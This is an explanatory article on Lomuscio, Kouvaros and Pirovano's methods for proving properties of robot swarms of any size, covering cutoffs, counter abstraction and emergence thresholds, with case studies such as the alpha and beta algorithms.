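# Alessio Lomuscio's work on verifying robot swarms and multi-agent systems of any size

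## Why is it hard to prove anything about a swarm of unknown size?

Parameterised verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove that a system of identical parts behaves correctly however many parts it has. Alessio Lomuscio has applied it to robot swarms and other multi-agent systems, in which several programs or machines each choose their own actions. He is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, according to his staff profile, *Professor Alessio Lomuscio*. His two main co-authors, Panagiotis Kouvaros and Edoardo Pirovano, wrote their doctoral theses under him. Kouvaros is now an assistant professor in Cyprus, according to the University of Limassol's profile *Dr Panagiotis Kouvaros*. Pirovano's thesis is *Parameterised model checking of probabilistic multi-agent systems* (2021). The group published its first papers in 2013, and its project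 summary, Imperial College London's *Verification of Swarm Systems*, dates the work from 2012 to 2020.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) define a robot swarm in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* as a collection of robots that all behave in the same way. The project summary mentions the surveillance and maintenance of industrial plants as possible uses. One plant may need twelve robots and another two hundred, and the designer of the control program doesn't know either number. Robots also fail, and a broken robot may still obstruct the others. This is one reason why Kouvaros and Lomuscio later included faulty behaviour in their models, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*.

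Size matters for correctness because extra agents can interfere with those already there, as Kouvaros (2015) points out in his thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose a nest has ten charging bays, and a robot that finds them all full waits in the doorway. If there are ten robots, none has to wait, but if there are eleven, one can block the door and trap the other ten. Checking the system with ten robots, however thoroughly, would not reveal this problem.

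### Model checking and the growth of the state space

Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a property written in logic. In a toy example that recurs in the Imperial papers, two trains run on separate circular tracks that share a tunnel with room for one train. Each train's local state is WAIT, TUNNEL or AWAY, and the controller's is GREEN or RED. A train can enter the tunnel only on green, and the light turns red when it enters and green again when it leaves. A global state is one combination of these local states, such as "train 1 waiting, train 2 in the tunnel, light red".

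There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations of states for the two trains and the light. Only eight can be reached by starting with both trains waiting and the light green, then following every action the rules allow. None of the eight has both trains in the tunnel. This proves that the trains never collide there, because every run, however long, stays within those eight.

For more complicated properties, the checker breaks the formula into parts and, starting with the smallest, labels each state with the parts that are true there. For example, to find the states from which the tunnel can become occupied, it labels the states where the tunnel is occupied, then any state with a step into a labelled one, and repeats until no new labels appear. *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gave an early algorithm whose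 running time grows linearly with the size of the formula and with the size of the graph of global states.

The number of states to check can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With n trains, the example has (n + 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states, or 20 for three trains, 6,144 for ten and more than eleven million for twenty. In general, n agents with k local states each can produce up to kⁿ combinations, not counting the states of the environment. Kouvaros measured the effect on a version with priority trains and normal trains, using the group's model checker MCMAS. Twenty trains of each kind gave about 2.3 × 10¹³ states and took 128 seconds. Thirty of each gave about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ and took 22 minutes. With forty of each, the program had not finished after an hour. MCMAS got that far only because it stores whole sets of states as compact Boolean formulas instead of listing them one by one.

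Faster computers would raise that limit somewhat, but they still couldn't check every size, because there are infinitely many. For any size N at which checking stops, someone can write rules that first fail at N + 1, as in the nest with N charging bays. A particular set of rules may well have a cutoff, a size beyond which nothing new can happen, but showing this takes a separate proof, however many sizes have passed the check.

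Simulation also tests only the swarm sizes that the engineer picks. Each run follows just one of very many possible sequences of events, so a thousand runs without a failure can still miss a rare sequence that ends in a blocked door. However, simulation can include physical detail (collisions, slipping wheels, uneven radio reception) that would be too much for a model checker to handle.

Another approach assumes infinitely many agents and uses a few equations to track the fraction of the swarm in each state. This takes little computation, and it usually gets more accurate as the swarm grows. But its results describe an infinite swarm, so they don't establish what a swarm of forty will do. They also don't track individual agents. If one train too many enters the tunnel in a system of a million trains, the fractions change by only one part in a million, even though there has been a collision.

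### One template, any number of agents

Reasoning about all sizes at once requires a single finite description that generates the system of each size. Lomuscio and his colleagues use a template agent, which has a finite set of local states including a starting state, a finite set of actions, a protocol that lists which actions each state allows, and a transition function that gives the next state. A second template describes the environment, which covers whatever the agents share, such as the tunnel's controller. The concrete system S(n) consists of n numbered copies of the template agent and one environment.

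Kouvaros also allows several templates, one for each role, so n becomes a list of numbers. In his model of foraging robots, the food sources are also agents, each with two states, found and not found.

The models treat time in two ways. In the interleaved models one action happens at a time, and the kind of action determines who takes part:

- an asynchronous action involves a single agent;
- an agent-environment action involves one agent and the environment, as when a train enters the tunnel and the light changes;
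- a global-synchronous action involves every agent and the environment, and can happen only if all of them are in states that allow it.

The thesis adds actions for all agents of one role and actions for a pair of agents with different roles, such as a robot and the food it has spotted. Interleaving suits robots that run on their own clocks.

In the synchronous models, the agents and the environment all act at every tick of a common clock. An agent's next state depends on its own action, the environment's action and the *set* of actions that the agents performed. Because it's a set, an agent can react to somebody halting, but not to who halted or how many did. The number of possible sets doesn't grow with the number of agents, n, so one rule works for swarms of every size. A rule that took the full list of actions would have to be rewritten for every n, since the list gets longer as agents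 are added.

### A logic of time and knowledge

The properties are written in temporal-epistemic logic, which describes what happens over time and what each agent knows. Its temporal part uses G for "always", F for "eventually" and A for "for all paths", where a path is one possible course of events. So AG p means that p holds at every moment on every path, and AF p means that every path reaches a moment when p holds.

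The epistemic part uses Kᵢ, read "agent i knows that". The formula Kᵢ p is true in a global state when p holds in every reachable global state in which agent i has the same local state. In the example with two trains, train 1 is in the tunnel in two of the eight reachable states, and train 2 is outside in both, so train 1 knows in those states that train 2 is not in the tunnel. Train 1 is waiting in three reachable states, and train 2 is in the tunnel in one of them, so a waiting train 1 does not know whether train 2 is in the tunnel.

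"Knowledge" here means how much an agent's local state reveals about the rest of the system, so the train can have it without reasoning. This is useful to an engineer who wants each robot to act safely on the information it has. Knowledge also depends on the size of the swarm. Adding agents can create more global states that look the same to agent i, so a robot in a swarm of eleven may not know something it would know in a swarm of ten.

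Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example of what one robot can know about the others. Robots move forward in step along parallel tracks, each with a sensor that may misreport its position by one place in either direction. Each robot halts once its sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal is to stop at position 2, 3 or 4. A robot that has halted knows that every other robot is within the goal region, but not that the others have halted, since their sensors may have given different readings.

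To state such things without fixing the number of agents, the group puts variables in place of agents' names. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2014), in *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, write the tunnel property as

∀i ∀j AG(Tᵢ → Kᵢ ¬Tⱼ)

where Tᵢ means that train i is in the tunnel. Read aloud: for any two different trains i and j, on every path and at every moment, if i is in the tunnel then i knows that j is not. For ninety trains this one line stands for 90 × 89 = 8,010 separate statements. Because the agents are interchangeable copies, the 2013 paper proves that checking the statement for agents 1 and 2 is enough. This keeps the formula short, but it leaves the number of systems infinite.

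### The general problem has no general solution

Given the templates that generate S(n) and a formula φ that mentions m different agents, the parameterised model checking problem is to decide whether the following holds:

for all n ≥ m, S(n) ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The condition n ≥ m is there because a statement about two different trains needs at least two trains.

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and every property. The interleaved models above show why. The environment can act as the control unit of a simple computer with two counters, with the value of each counter being the number of agents in a certain local state. An agent-environment action moves exactly one agent into or out of that state,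 which adds or subtracts one. A global-synchronous action that is allowed in every local state except the counter's can happen only when no agent is in that state, so it tests whether the counter is zero. S(n) can then simulate the computer for as long as the two counters add up to no more than n. The property "no S(n) ever reaches the halting state" is therefore true exactly when the computer runs forever. With suitable coding, two counters are enough to run any program, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

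This result rules out a single method that works for every swarm, but it does not rule out verifying any particular one. Researchers have responded in several ways, one of which is to restrict the systems. The 2013 model of Kouvaros and Lomuscio has no agent-environment actions, so agents act alone or all together. Without those actions, the control unit in the construction above cannot tie its steps to the movement of a single agent, and the problem becomes decidable. However, the model cannot describe a tunnel controller that deals with one train at a time.

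Another approach is to restrict the properties that can be checked. Most of this work leaves out the operator "next", which refers to the next step, because it can be used to count agents. Kouvaros repeats a standard example in which processes in a ring pass a token in one direction. The statement "whenever process 1 has the token, it has it again exactly five steps later" is true only if the ring has five members. Few engineers would need such statements to specify a swarm, so this looks like a mild restriction, at least where exact timing isn't required.

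The remaining option is to accept a procedure that sometimes gives no answer, or one that needs a person to guide it. Lomuscio and Pirovano do the first for swarms whose agents act at random. They note that the problem is undecidable for these swarms too, and offer a partial decision procedure.

A procedure is sound if every verdict it gives is right, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. Kouvaros proves that his method for the synchronous models is both sound and complete. His method for the interleaved models in general is only sound, and on some inputs it may run forever. A safety case requires soundness, because a wrong "yes" is worse than no answer. An incomplete procedure can use up time and leave some cases undecided, and a property it fails to prove may still be true.

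The group built these methods into software. The open-source tool MCMAS checks a multi-agent system with a fixed number of agents against temporal-epistemic formulas. Its extension MCMAS-P takes templates and an indexed formula as input, works out which concrete systems are enough to decide the formula for every size, and passes those to MCMAS. For the robots with faulty sensors, Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that plain MCMAS could not finish building the model for ninety robots within an hour. MCMAS-P built and checked a system of two robots in under a tenth of a second, and a cutoff theorem extends that result to any larger number.

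## When does checking a few agents settle the matter for any number?

Checking a few agents is enough when the system has a small cutoff. A number c is a cutoff if a property holds in every system of c or more agents exactly when it holds in the system with exactly c agents. An engineer who knows the cutoff needs to check only that system and any smaller systems that matter.

For a single property, a cutoff in this sense always exists. If the property fails at some size, that size is a cutoff, because checking it reveals the failure. If the property never fails, every size is a cutoff. But no algorithm can find a cutoff in every case, because the general problem is undecidable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for types of system in which they can prove that one small number is a cutoff for every property that mentions a given number of agents.

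### Why two trains are enough

The train and tunnel example shows how such a proof works. The property is that a train in the tunnel knows that no other train is there. It holds for two trains, and comparing the two-train system with the ten-train system shows that it must also hold for ten.

If we delete every move by trains 3 to 10 from any run of the ten-train system, what remains is a legal run for two trains. Only the light could make it illegal, by being red when train 1 or 2 enters. But each train turns the light red on entering and green on leaving. Whenever train 1 or 2 enters in the long run, the tunnel is empty, so it is also empty in the shortened run and the light is green. If ten trains could reach a state with trains 1 and 2 both in the tunnel, two trains could reach one as well, and they can't. It follows that when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is outside,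 because it would fail to know this only if some reachable state had both of them inside.

In the other direction, any run of two trains is also a run of ten in which the other eight wait forever, so if the property fails for two trains, it also fails for ten. The same reasoning works for any number of trains, so two is a cutoff.

Each half of this argument shows that one system simulates another, meaning that it can match every relevant step the other takes. If S(2) simulates S(n), then S(2) has every relevant behaviour of S(n), so anything true of all paths in S(2) is also true of all paths in S(n). The cutoff theorems cover only properties of the form "for all paths" because a claim that a path with some property exists could be true in S(2) but false in S(n).

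### Agents that act alone or all together

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's first model, published in 2013, an agent acts either alone or together with all the others. They prove that the smallest cutoff for a property is then the number of agents mentioned in it. The templates don't have to meet any further condition.

If the property mentions agents 1 to k, the proof compares S(k) with a larger system S(n). Going from S(n) to S(k) is easy, because the extra agents can be ignored. Deleting an action that an agent takes alone affects nobody else, and if all n agents can take a joint action, the first k can too. Going from S(k) to S(n) is harder than it was with the trains, because the extra agents can't stay idle. An idle agent might be in a state that doesn't allow the next joint action, which would block everyone. The proof therefore has the extra agents copy agent 1. Whenever agent 1 acts alone,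 each of them takes the same action before anything else happens. They are then in the same state as agent 1 when a joint action comes up, so they can take it if agent 1 can.

The copying adds steps to the run. These can change the truth value of a formula about agents 1 to k only if it uses the "next" operator, which makes it possible to count steps. In the 2013 example of robots on parallel tracks, every robot moves one place, then all of them synchronise before any can move again. With n robots, robot 1 therefore needs at least n + 2 steps to reach position 2: n moves, one joint action and one more move. The statement "robot 1 is not at position 2 at any of the first five steps" is therefore false for three robots and true for four. Although the statement mentions only one robot, checking it with one robot would give the wrong answer for every swarm of four or more.

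This theorem let MCMAS-P settle the case of the robots with faulty sensors by checking only two of them. Two robots have 201 reachable states. Plain MCMAS took 18 seconds to check thirty robots, which have about 1.3 × 10²⁷ reachable states, and more than 14 minutes to check sixty, which have about 3.6 × 10⁵⁷.

Agents in this model can hardly interact, since one can affect another only by allowing or blocking a joint action. The model can't represent the nest with ten charging bays, where a single robot's chance of getting out changes when the eleventh robot arrives. In the model, whether a property of one robot holds doesn't depend on the number of robots. The theorem is so strong because the model leaves out most of the ways extra agents could cause harm.

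### Agents that share an environment

The trains need a controller that deals with one train at a time. In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems with Parameterised Environments*, also from 2013, Kouvaros and Lomuscio added actions that involve one agent and the environment. They first proved that some systems of this kind have no cutoff that works for all properties mentioning a given number of agents.

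Their example has a template agent with three states, here called START, ACTIVE and SPENT. From START, an agent can take action a, which moves it permanently to SPENT, or action b, which moves it to ACTIVE. An agent in ACTIVE can later return to START on its own. The environment makes the two actions alternate, starting with a. Each visit to ACTIVE therefore requires another agent to move to SPENT first, so n agents can make at most n − 1 visits between them.

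The statement "agent 1 never makes k visits to ACTIVE" is true for k agents or fewer and false for more. For any proposed cutoff c, the statement with k = c is therefore true in S(c) and false in S(c + 1). The published proof uses the same idea with a longer formula about two agents.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio then rule out such cases by requiring that the environment be able to simulate the agent. In a system with one agent and the environment, whenever the agent can get, by its own moves, to a state where it could take a shared action, the environment must already allow that action. The train system meets this condition. When the train is waiting to enter the tunnel, the light is green. When it is in the tunnel, the light is red, and that state allows it to leave. When it is away, it can come back and enter, and the light is green again. The system with SPENT agents fails at the first step,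 because an agent in START could take b while the environment allows only a. MCMAS-P tests the condition automatically by model checking S(1).

The condition works because it makes the environment behave like a lock. In its initial state, the environment must be ready for a new agent, and the model allows each shared action in only one state of the environment. Whenever the environment switches from one agent to another, it must therefore have returned to its initial state. Everything one agent did with the environment can then be deleted without affecting what remains, just as trains 3 to 10 could be. Kouvaros likewise describes such an environment as a controller that gives one agent at a time access to a shared resource.

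When the condition holds, the cutoff is the number of agents the property refers to, or two if it refers to only one. For the trains, MCMAS-P ran the test and checked the two-train system in under a tenth of a second. The charging nest correctly fails the test, because an environment that counts free bays is not back in its initial state when the second robot arrives.

### Three classes of interaction

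Kouvaros extended these results to systems in which agents have different roles, in the thesis and in a 2016 article with Lomuscio in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. There are three classes, which differ in the actions they allow.

| Class | An agent can act | Example | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFE | alone, with everyone in its role, or with everyone | robots with faulty sensors | yes | yes |
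| SGS | alone, with the environment, or with everyone | trains and tunnel | yes | no |
| SMR | alone, with the environment, or with one agent of another role | foraging robots | yes | no |

The methods for SGS and SMR first test whether the environment can simulate the agents, and they give no answer for a system that fails this test. The method for SFE doesn't need the test, so it always gives an answer.

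In SMR, an action by two agents of different roles must leave one of them unchanged, as when a robot observes a food source. In a large swarm the unchanged partner could be any agent, so the small system needs a stand-in for it. For each role, Kouvaros therefore adds the number of agents of that role that the property mentions to the number of local states in which such an agent can be the unchanged partner. For example, one property of the foraging robots is that whenever a food source is found, every robot knows it. This property mentions one robot and one source. A robot can be the unchanged partner in one state and a source can be the unchanged partner in two, so the cutoff is 1 + 1 = 2 robots and 1 + 2 = 3 sources.

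### Counter abstraction

Neither 2013 method can handle swarms in which robots react to how many neighbours they have. In 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio addressed such swarms with counter abstraction, which replaces the unlimited part of the swarm with something finite.

If the property mentions m agents, the method keeps those m agents and the environment unchanged and uses a single abstract agent to represent all the others. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of the others occupies. A template with k local states gives at most 2ᵏ − 1 such sets, whatever the size of the swarm.

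When one of these other agents moves from one local state to another, the new state joins the set. The old state stays in the set only if another agent is still in it. The set does not record how many agents are in each state, so the abstract system allows the old state either to stay or to drop out. For example, if all the other trains are waiting, the set is {WAIT}. When one of them enters the tunnel, the set becomes either {TUNNEL} or {WAIT, TUNNEL}. A joint action moves all the agents at once, and it can happen only if every state in the set allows it.

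Every step a real swarm can take has a counterpart in the abstract system. If one finite check shows that the property holds there, it holds for every swarm with more than m agents.

If the property fails in the abstract system, we can't conclude that it fails in a real swarm, because the failing run may be one that no real swarm can produce. In the train example, suppose the property mentions trains 1 and 2, and one of the other trains enters the tunnel and leaves it. The light turns green, but the abstract system allows two outcomes, and in one of them TUNNEL stays in the set, as if another train were still inside. Train 1 now enters and the light turns red. The abstract system can then turn the light green again, as if that other train had left, and train 2 enters while train 1 is still inside. This collision cannot happen with any number of real trains.

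After such a failure, the method looks for a cutoff. It takes c = m + 1, then m + 2 and so on, and compares S(c) with an abstract system that tracks c − 1 agents exactly. The comparison succeeds if S(c) can match every action that the m mentioned agents take in the abstract system, and if any extra agents can always reach a state that allows the next joint action. The second condition ensures that a bigger swarm can't get stuck where a smaller one would not. If both hold, then c is a cutoff, and checking S(m) up to S(c) is enough. If no c passes, the search never ends.

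The 2015 paper also defines a cutoff more strictly. A property that fails in S(c) must also fail in every larger system, so a single failed check is enough to rule it out for all of them. Under the 2013 definition, the property might hold again at some larger size.

### The alpha algorithm

The main test case was the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm of robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot counts the neighbours within range, and it is connected if there are at least α of them, where α is a number that the designer chooses. It is also in one of two modes, forward or coherence, and follows four rules:

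- in forward mode and connected, it moves forward;
- in forward mode and not connected, it turns round and switches to coherence mode;
- in coherence mode and not connected, it moves forward;
- in coherence mode and connected, it turns 90 degrees left or right at random and switches to forward mode.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), had already model checked this algorithm for fixed numbers of robots. Their robots move on a square grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot leaving on the right comes back on the left. With a range of 1, a robot detects others in the eight squares around it. They checked whether every robot is connected infinitely often, which allows a robot to lose touch as long as it always finds the swarm again.

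The result depended on how Dixon and colleagues modelled time. When the robots took turns or ran at different speeds, the property failed even for two robots. They judged those runs unrealistic, because real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so two robots that lose each other react at almost the same time. When all robots moved at once, the property held for two robots and failed for three on every grid they tried.

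In one failing run, with α = 1, two robots travel north, one directly behind the other. The third heads south and loses contact after one step. It turns round and follows the others north, but at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two still have each other as neighbours, so they don't react. In a different failing run, with α = 2, all three robots end up travelling north and none of them has two neighbours. Dixon and colleagues reproduced both kinds of run in a simulator. They trace them to a flaw that the algorithm's designer, Nembrini, already knew about, which is that a robot joined to the rest by a single link can drift away unnoticed. They also prove that a failing run of this sort on one grid gives a failing run on any larger grid.

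These checks left open whether adding more robots, perhaps a fourth or a tenth, would keep the swarm connected. Three robots on a 5 × 5 grid already meant about eight million combinations of position, direction and mode. Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied this question on a 5 × 5 grid with a range of 1, and report using α = 2. They strengthened the property slightly, to "each robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often".

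The abstract system failed, so MCMAS-P searched for a cutoff and found one at three robots. The simulation test took about 9 minutes, and checking the three-robot system, which has 177,243 states, took about 15 seconds. The property was false for one robot, true for two and false for three. Because three is a cutoff in the strict sense, the property is also false for every larger swarm. Checking sizes one by one could not have shown this, and it also quickly became impractical, taking 197 seconds for five robots and running out of time for seven.

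The experiment probably used α = 1 rather than the reported value of 2. If α were 2, a swarm of two robots could never stay connected, since each has only one possible neighbour, but the paper gives the property as true for two robots. The paper's counterexample also fits α = 1, since two robots go east together and remain connected while a third, which first went west, trails behind.

The verdict is easy to believe because the same kind of run works at any size. All robots start in one square, then one goes west and the others go east. After one step the lone robot is out of range, and it then follows the rest forever, two squares behind. Adding robots to the eastbound group doesn't change this. The run is a counterexample for every swarm of at least three robots when α = 1, and at least four when α = 2.

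However, a negative verdict shows only that at least one possible run fails, not how often runs fail. In a swarm of forty, thirty-nine robots are very unlikely to pick the same random direction, although less extreme runs may also fail. An engineer might accept such failures if they are rare, but would need a probabilistic analysis to find out whether they are.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio add that their result is for robots with no way of avoiding collisions, so any number of them can share a square. Their method can't include collision avoidance because it assumes a finite arena. If each square held at most one robot, a 5 × 5 grid would be full at twenty-five, and asking about larger swarms would make no sense. Dixon and colleagues could model avoidance because they had only two or three robots to place. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also concede that, because of the conditions they put on their models,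 their method applies to only a small fraction of possible swarms.

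## Can one prove that a group behaviour appears once the swarm is large enough?

The charging nest works with ten robots and fails with eleven. Designers of swarms usually hope for the reverse, where a handful of robots achieves little but a large group flocks, covers an area or agrees on a destination. Such behaviour is often called emergent, a word with no generally accepted definition. In 2015 Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, proposed one. A property φ is emergent if there is a number t, the emergence threshold, such that

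S(n) ⊨ φ for all n ≥ t

Below t, the property may hold or fail.

Suppose that each agent performs action a or action b at every step, and that a lamp lights only when both actions occur at once. One agent can never light the lamp, but two or more can. The property "the lamp can light" is therefore emergent, with a threshold of 2. By the definition, every larger number is also a threshold.

A threshold is specific to one formula, whereas the cutoffs in the previous section work for every formula that mentions a given number of agents. This is why Kouvaros and Lomuscio have a sound and complete procedure for finding thresholds even though some systems have no such cutoff. In his thesis, Kouvaros describes a synchronous system similar to the one with SPENT agents, where each round trip by agent 1 uses up another agent. The formula "Agent 1 can make k round trips" therefore has a threshold of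 k + 1, but no single number works for every k.

### Finding the threshold

The 2015 procedure uses the synchronous model, but the robots are on a square arena whose edges wrap round, and each robot can react only to the actions of other robots within its range. Its inputs are the templates and a formula φ that mentions m robots.

The procedure first builds an abstract model much like the one in counter abstraction. For each step, this model also lists the moves made by at least one robot that φ doesn't mention. As before, it allows some impossible runs, such as one where agent 1 makes round trips forever and the supply of other agents never runs out.

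The next step removes those endless repetitions. The temporal depth d of a formula is the number of temporal operators nested inside one another, so AF AG p has depth 2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that once a cycle has repeated more than d + 1 times, further repetitions do not change whether the formula is true. The procedure therefore keeps only the paths on which no cycle repeats more than d + 1 times, which leaves a finite tree.

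It then counts how many agents a real swarm would need to follow each path in the tree. If agents in one local state make three different moves at the same step, at least three agents must be in that state, and the count must trace them back to the start. The number t is the largest count plus m. Kouvaros applies this method to a synchronous version of the robots with faulty sensors. The property is that a robot that has halted knows that every other robot will have halted two steps later. He allows four robots for each of four rounds and adds the two robots in the property, which makes 18.

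φ has the same truth value in every swarm of t or more robots, so a model checker needs to check only S(t). If φ is true there, t is an emergence threshold for φ, and if it is false, t is a threshold for the negation of φ.

### Why extra robots only add possibilities

This argument depends on robots sensing which actions their neighbours perform, but not how many neighbours perform each one. An extra robot can copy robot 1 from the start, as in the first 2013 proof. It then adds no new action to any set, so the other robots behave as before. So n + 1 robots can do whatever n robots can do. Since the number of possible sets is finite, adding robots eventually produces no new behaviour that matters to φ. If robots could count, a lamp might light only in swarms of even size, and neither "the lamp can light" nor its negation would have a threshold.

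The copying argument also limits what can emerge. If five robots have a run in which they fail to flock, fifty robots have one too, in which forty-five of them copy robot 1. A growing swarm can therefore lose a property of the form "on every path", but never gain one. "The swarm always flocks" can be emergent in this model only if it already holds for small swarms. A larger swarm can gain a possibility, such as lighting the lamp. As with the alpha algorithm, the failing runs may be very rare in practice.

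### The Beta algorithm

The test case in the 2015 paper was the beta algorithm, a successor to the alpha algorithm that addresses its weakness with single links. Nembrini and Winfield describe the original version in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*. Each robot tells its neighbours which other robots are in range. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its neighbours can still detect the lost robot. If β or fewer can, it turns back. Otherwise, if it has gained neighbours, it picks a new heading at random.

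Kouvaros and Lomuscio modelled a simplified version of the algorithm on a 5 × 5 arena with a range of 1 and β = 0, so that a robot turns back only if none of its neighbours can detect the lost one. (They write that the number of neighbours that can detect it must be "less than" β, in which case no robot would ever turn back, but the full encoding in the thesis follows the original rule.) They asked whether every robot knows that, from some moment on, it will always be connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of neighbours.

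The procedure gave a threshold of 16. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, and conclude that no swarm of 16 or more settles into a stable cluster. They don't report running one, and they leave building a tool to future work. Sixteen may not be the smallest threshold, and checking S(16) alone doesn't settle the question for swarms of 2 to 15 robots. Kouvaros covers these in his thesis by requiring a check of every size from 2 to 16, but he too writes only what a checker would return.

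A run sketched in the thesis shows, without any of these checks, that the property is false for every swarm of two or more robots. All the robots start in one cell, and one group goes north while the other goes south. After one step the groups are two cells apart and out of range. No robot has a neighbour that can still detect the other group, so they all turn back. They meet in the starting cell, pass each other, lose contact and turn back again, and this repeats forever. The run needs only two robots, and any number can join either group. In the thesis's encoding, robots don't change heading when they meet, because they count occupied cells instead of neighbours. Even if they did pick new headings, they could still pick opposite ones every time.

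The verdict is right for this model, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm as its designers meant it to be used. In simulations, Nembrini and Winfield found that β = 2 was enough to keep a swarm together. With β = 1, nearly all swarms broke up when a beacon drew them along, and β = 0 is weaker still. The designers' goal was also less strict. They count a swarm as coherent if no break in its network lasts longer than about ten rounds of messages, and in the run above the groups meet again after one round apart.

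Nembrini and Winfield's tests with up to seven real robots went worse than their simulations, and groups typically broke up after about two minutes. They attributed this largely to interference between the robots' infra-red sensors, which made the robots dodge obstacles that weren't there. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's model doesn't include sensor errors of this kind.

### Agreeing by majority

A robot that follows the majority has to know how many neighbours hold each opinion, so a set of actions is not enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, therefore track the proportion of the swarm in each local state, a method they call weighted abstraction. They round the proportions to a fixed list of values, which keeps the model finite.

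In their example, robots choose between site A, of quality 8, and site B, of quality 4. At every step, each robot in the nest adopts the opinion that most of 25 randomly chosen robots there hold. After a time proportional to the quality of the site it favours, it leaves to explore that site for a similar time, and it doesn't vote while it is away. If a proportion a of the robots in the nest favours A, the chance that A has a majority among 25 of them is

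P(a) = Σ C(25, r) aʳ (1 − a)²⁵⁻ʳ, summed over r = 13 to 25

where C(25, r) is the number of ways to choose r robots out of 25. The model then gives opinion A to exactly this proportion of the robots in the nest at the next step.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that their tool built and checked the model in about 5 seconds. The check showed that the swarm always reaches a lasting consensus on A, the better site, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that every robot knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

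The theorem behind this result covers only swarms "much greater" than the neighbourhood, because the formula treats the 25 robots as independent draws. Suppose 90% of the robots in the nest favour A. The formula then gives a 7.2% chance that all 25 favour A. The true figure is 6.9% for a nest of 1,000 robots and 4.8% for a nest of 100. The paper doesn't give a size at which the approximation becomes good enough, so an engineer with a swarm of 200 can't tell whether the theorem applies.

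The model also replaces chance with averages. Chance can tip an evenly split real swarm either way, but the model follows only the average outcome. Rounding is another problem, since a single dissenter in a very large swarm may round to zero. The equations for infinite swarms have the same weakness.

The most serious problem is that the published definitions allow any initial split of opinions, including one where every robot favours B. In that case no robot can ever adopt A, because robots get new opinions only from each other. Even if 30% favour A at the start, the formula leaves 1.7% after one step and practically nobody after two. No robot has left the nest by then, so A's higher quality cannot have had any effect. Kouvaros and Lomuscio themselves cite research showing that the simplest majority rule settles on whichever opinion was more common at the start.

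So the claim that the swarm always chooses the better site doesn't follow from the definitions in the paper. Either the tool checked fewer starting splits than the paper allows, or the reported result is wrong. This objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that the swarm agrees on one of the two sites.

### Emergence with a probability and a deadline

In 2018, Lomuscio and Pirovano extended the definition of emergence to swarms whose agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their local state, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. The properties have the form "with probability at least x, this happens within k steps". The deadline matters because the general problem is undecidable without one, as they point out in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*.

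When agents act at random, a larger swarm can meet a guarantee that a smaller one doesn't. Suppose the agents with the lamp choose a or b with equal probability. The chance that n agents light the lamp at the first step is 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is 50% for two agents, 98.4% for seven and 99.2% for eight. The property "with probability at least 0.99, the lamp lights at the first step" therefore has a threshold of 8.

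The general method also relies on the fact that, in a large enough swarm, every action that some agent could perform at a given step almost certainly occurs. The abstract model therefore contains only the environment and the agents that the property mentions, and every possible action occurs at every step. An ordinary probabilistic model checker then computes the probability y that the event happens in this model before the deadline. The property is emergent if y is greater than x and not emergent if y is less than x.

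When y is greater than x, the method also calculates a threshold, a swarm size large enough that every possible action occurs at every step with probability greater than x/y. To ensure this, Lomuscio and Pirovano require at least one agent to follow each route that a single agent could take before the deadline. Finding the threshold is then a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a person must draw to get a full set. Here the routes are the coupons and each agent is one draw.

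If y equals x, the procedure checks the smallest system for which the property makes sense and applies the result to large swarms too. This rule can give a wrong answer, although Lomuscio and Pirovano argue that adding agents only makes the system more like the abstract model. Suppose each agent performs a, b or c at random, and a buzzer sounds if exactly two of the three actions occur at the first step. The property to check is that the buzzer stays silent with probability 1. This holds in the abstract model, where all three actions occur, and for one agent, so the procedure reports a threshold of 1. But in every swarm of two or more agents, exactly two actions can occur and set off the buzzer. The procedure is therefore not sound for ties, contrary to the published theorem. Ties are likely when an engineer asks for certainty, and asking for a probability of 0.999 instead would avoid the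 problem in this example.

Lomuscio and Pirovano tested their tool on an ant coverage algorithm by Koenig and colleagues, designed for jobs such as surveillance and cleaning. Each cell of a grid holds a number. An ant adds one to the number in its cell, reads the numbers in the four neighbouring cells and moves to the cell with the lowest, breaking ties at random. All ants start in the same cell, and the edges of the grid wrap round. The property tested is that the ants visit every cell within k steps with probability at least p. For each grid, the researchers found the smallest k for which this property is emergent and calculated the threshold.

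| Grid | Deadline k | Ants for p = 0.25 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | Time to find threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 2.3 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 13 | 70 | 85 | 105 | 145 | 183 | 81 seconds |
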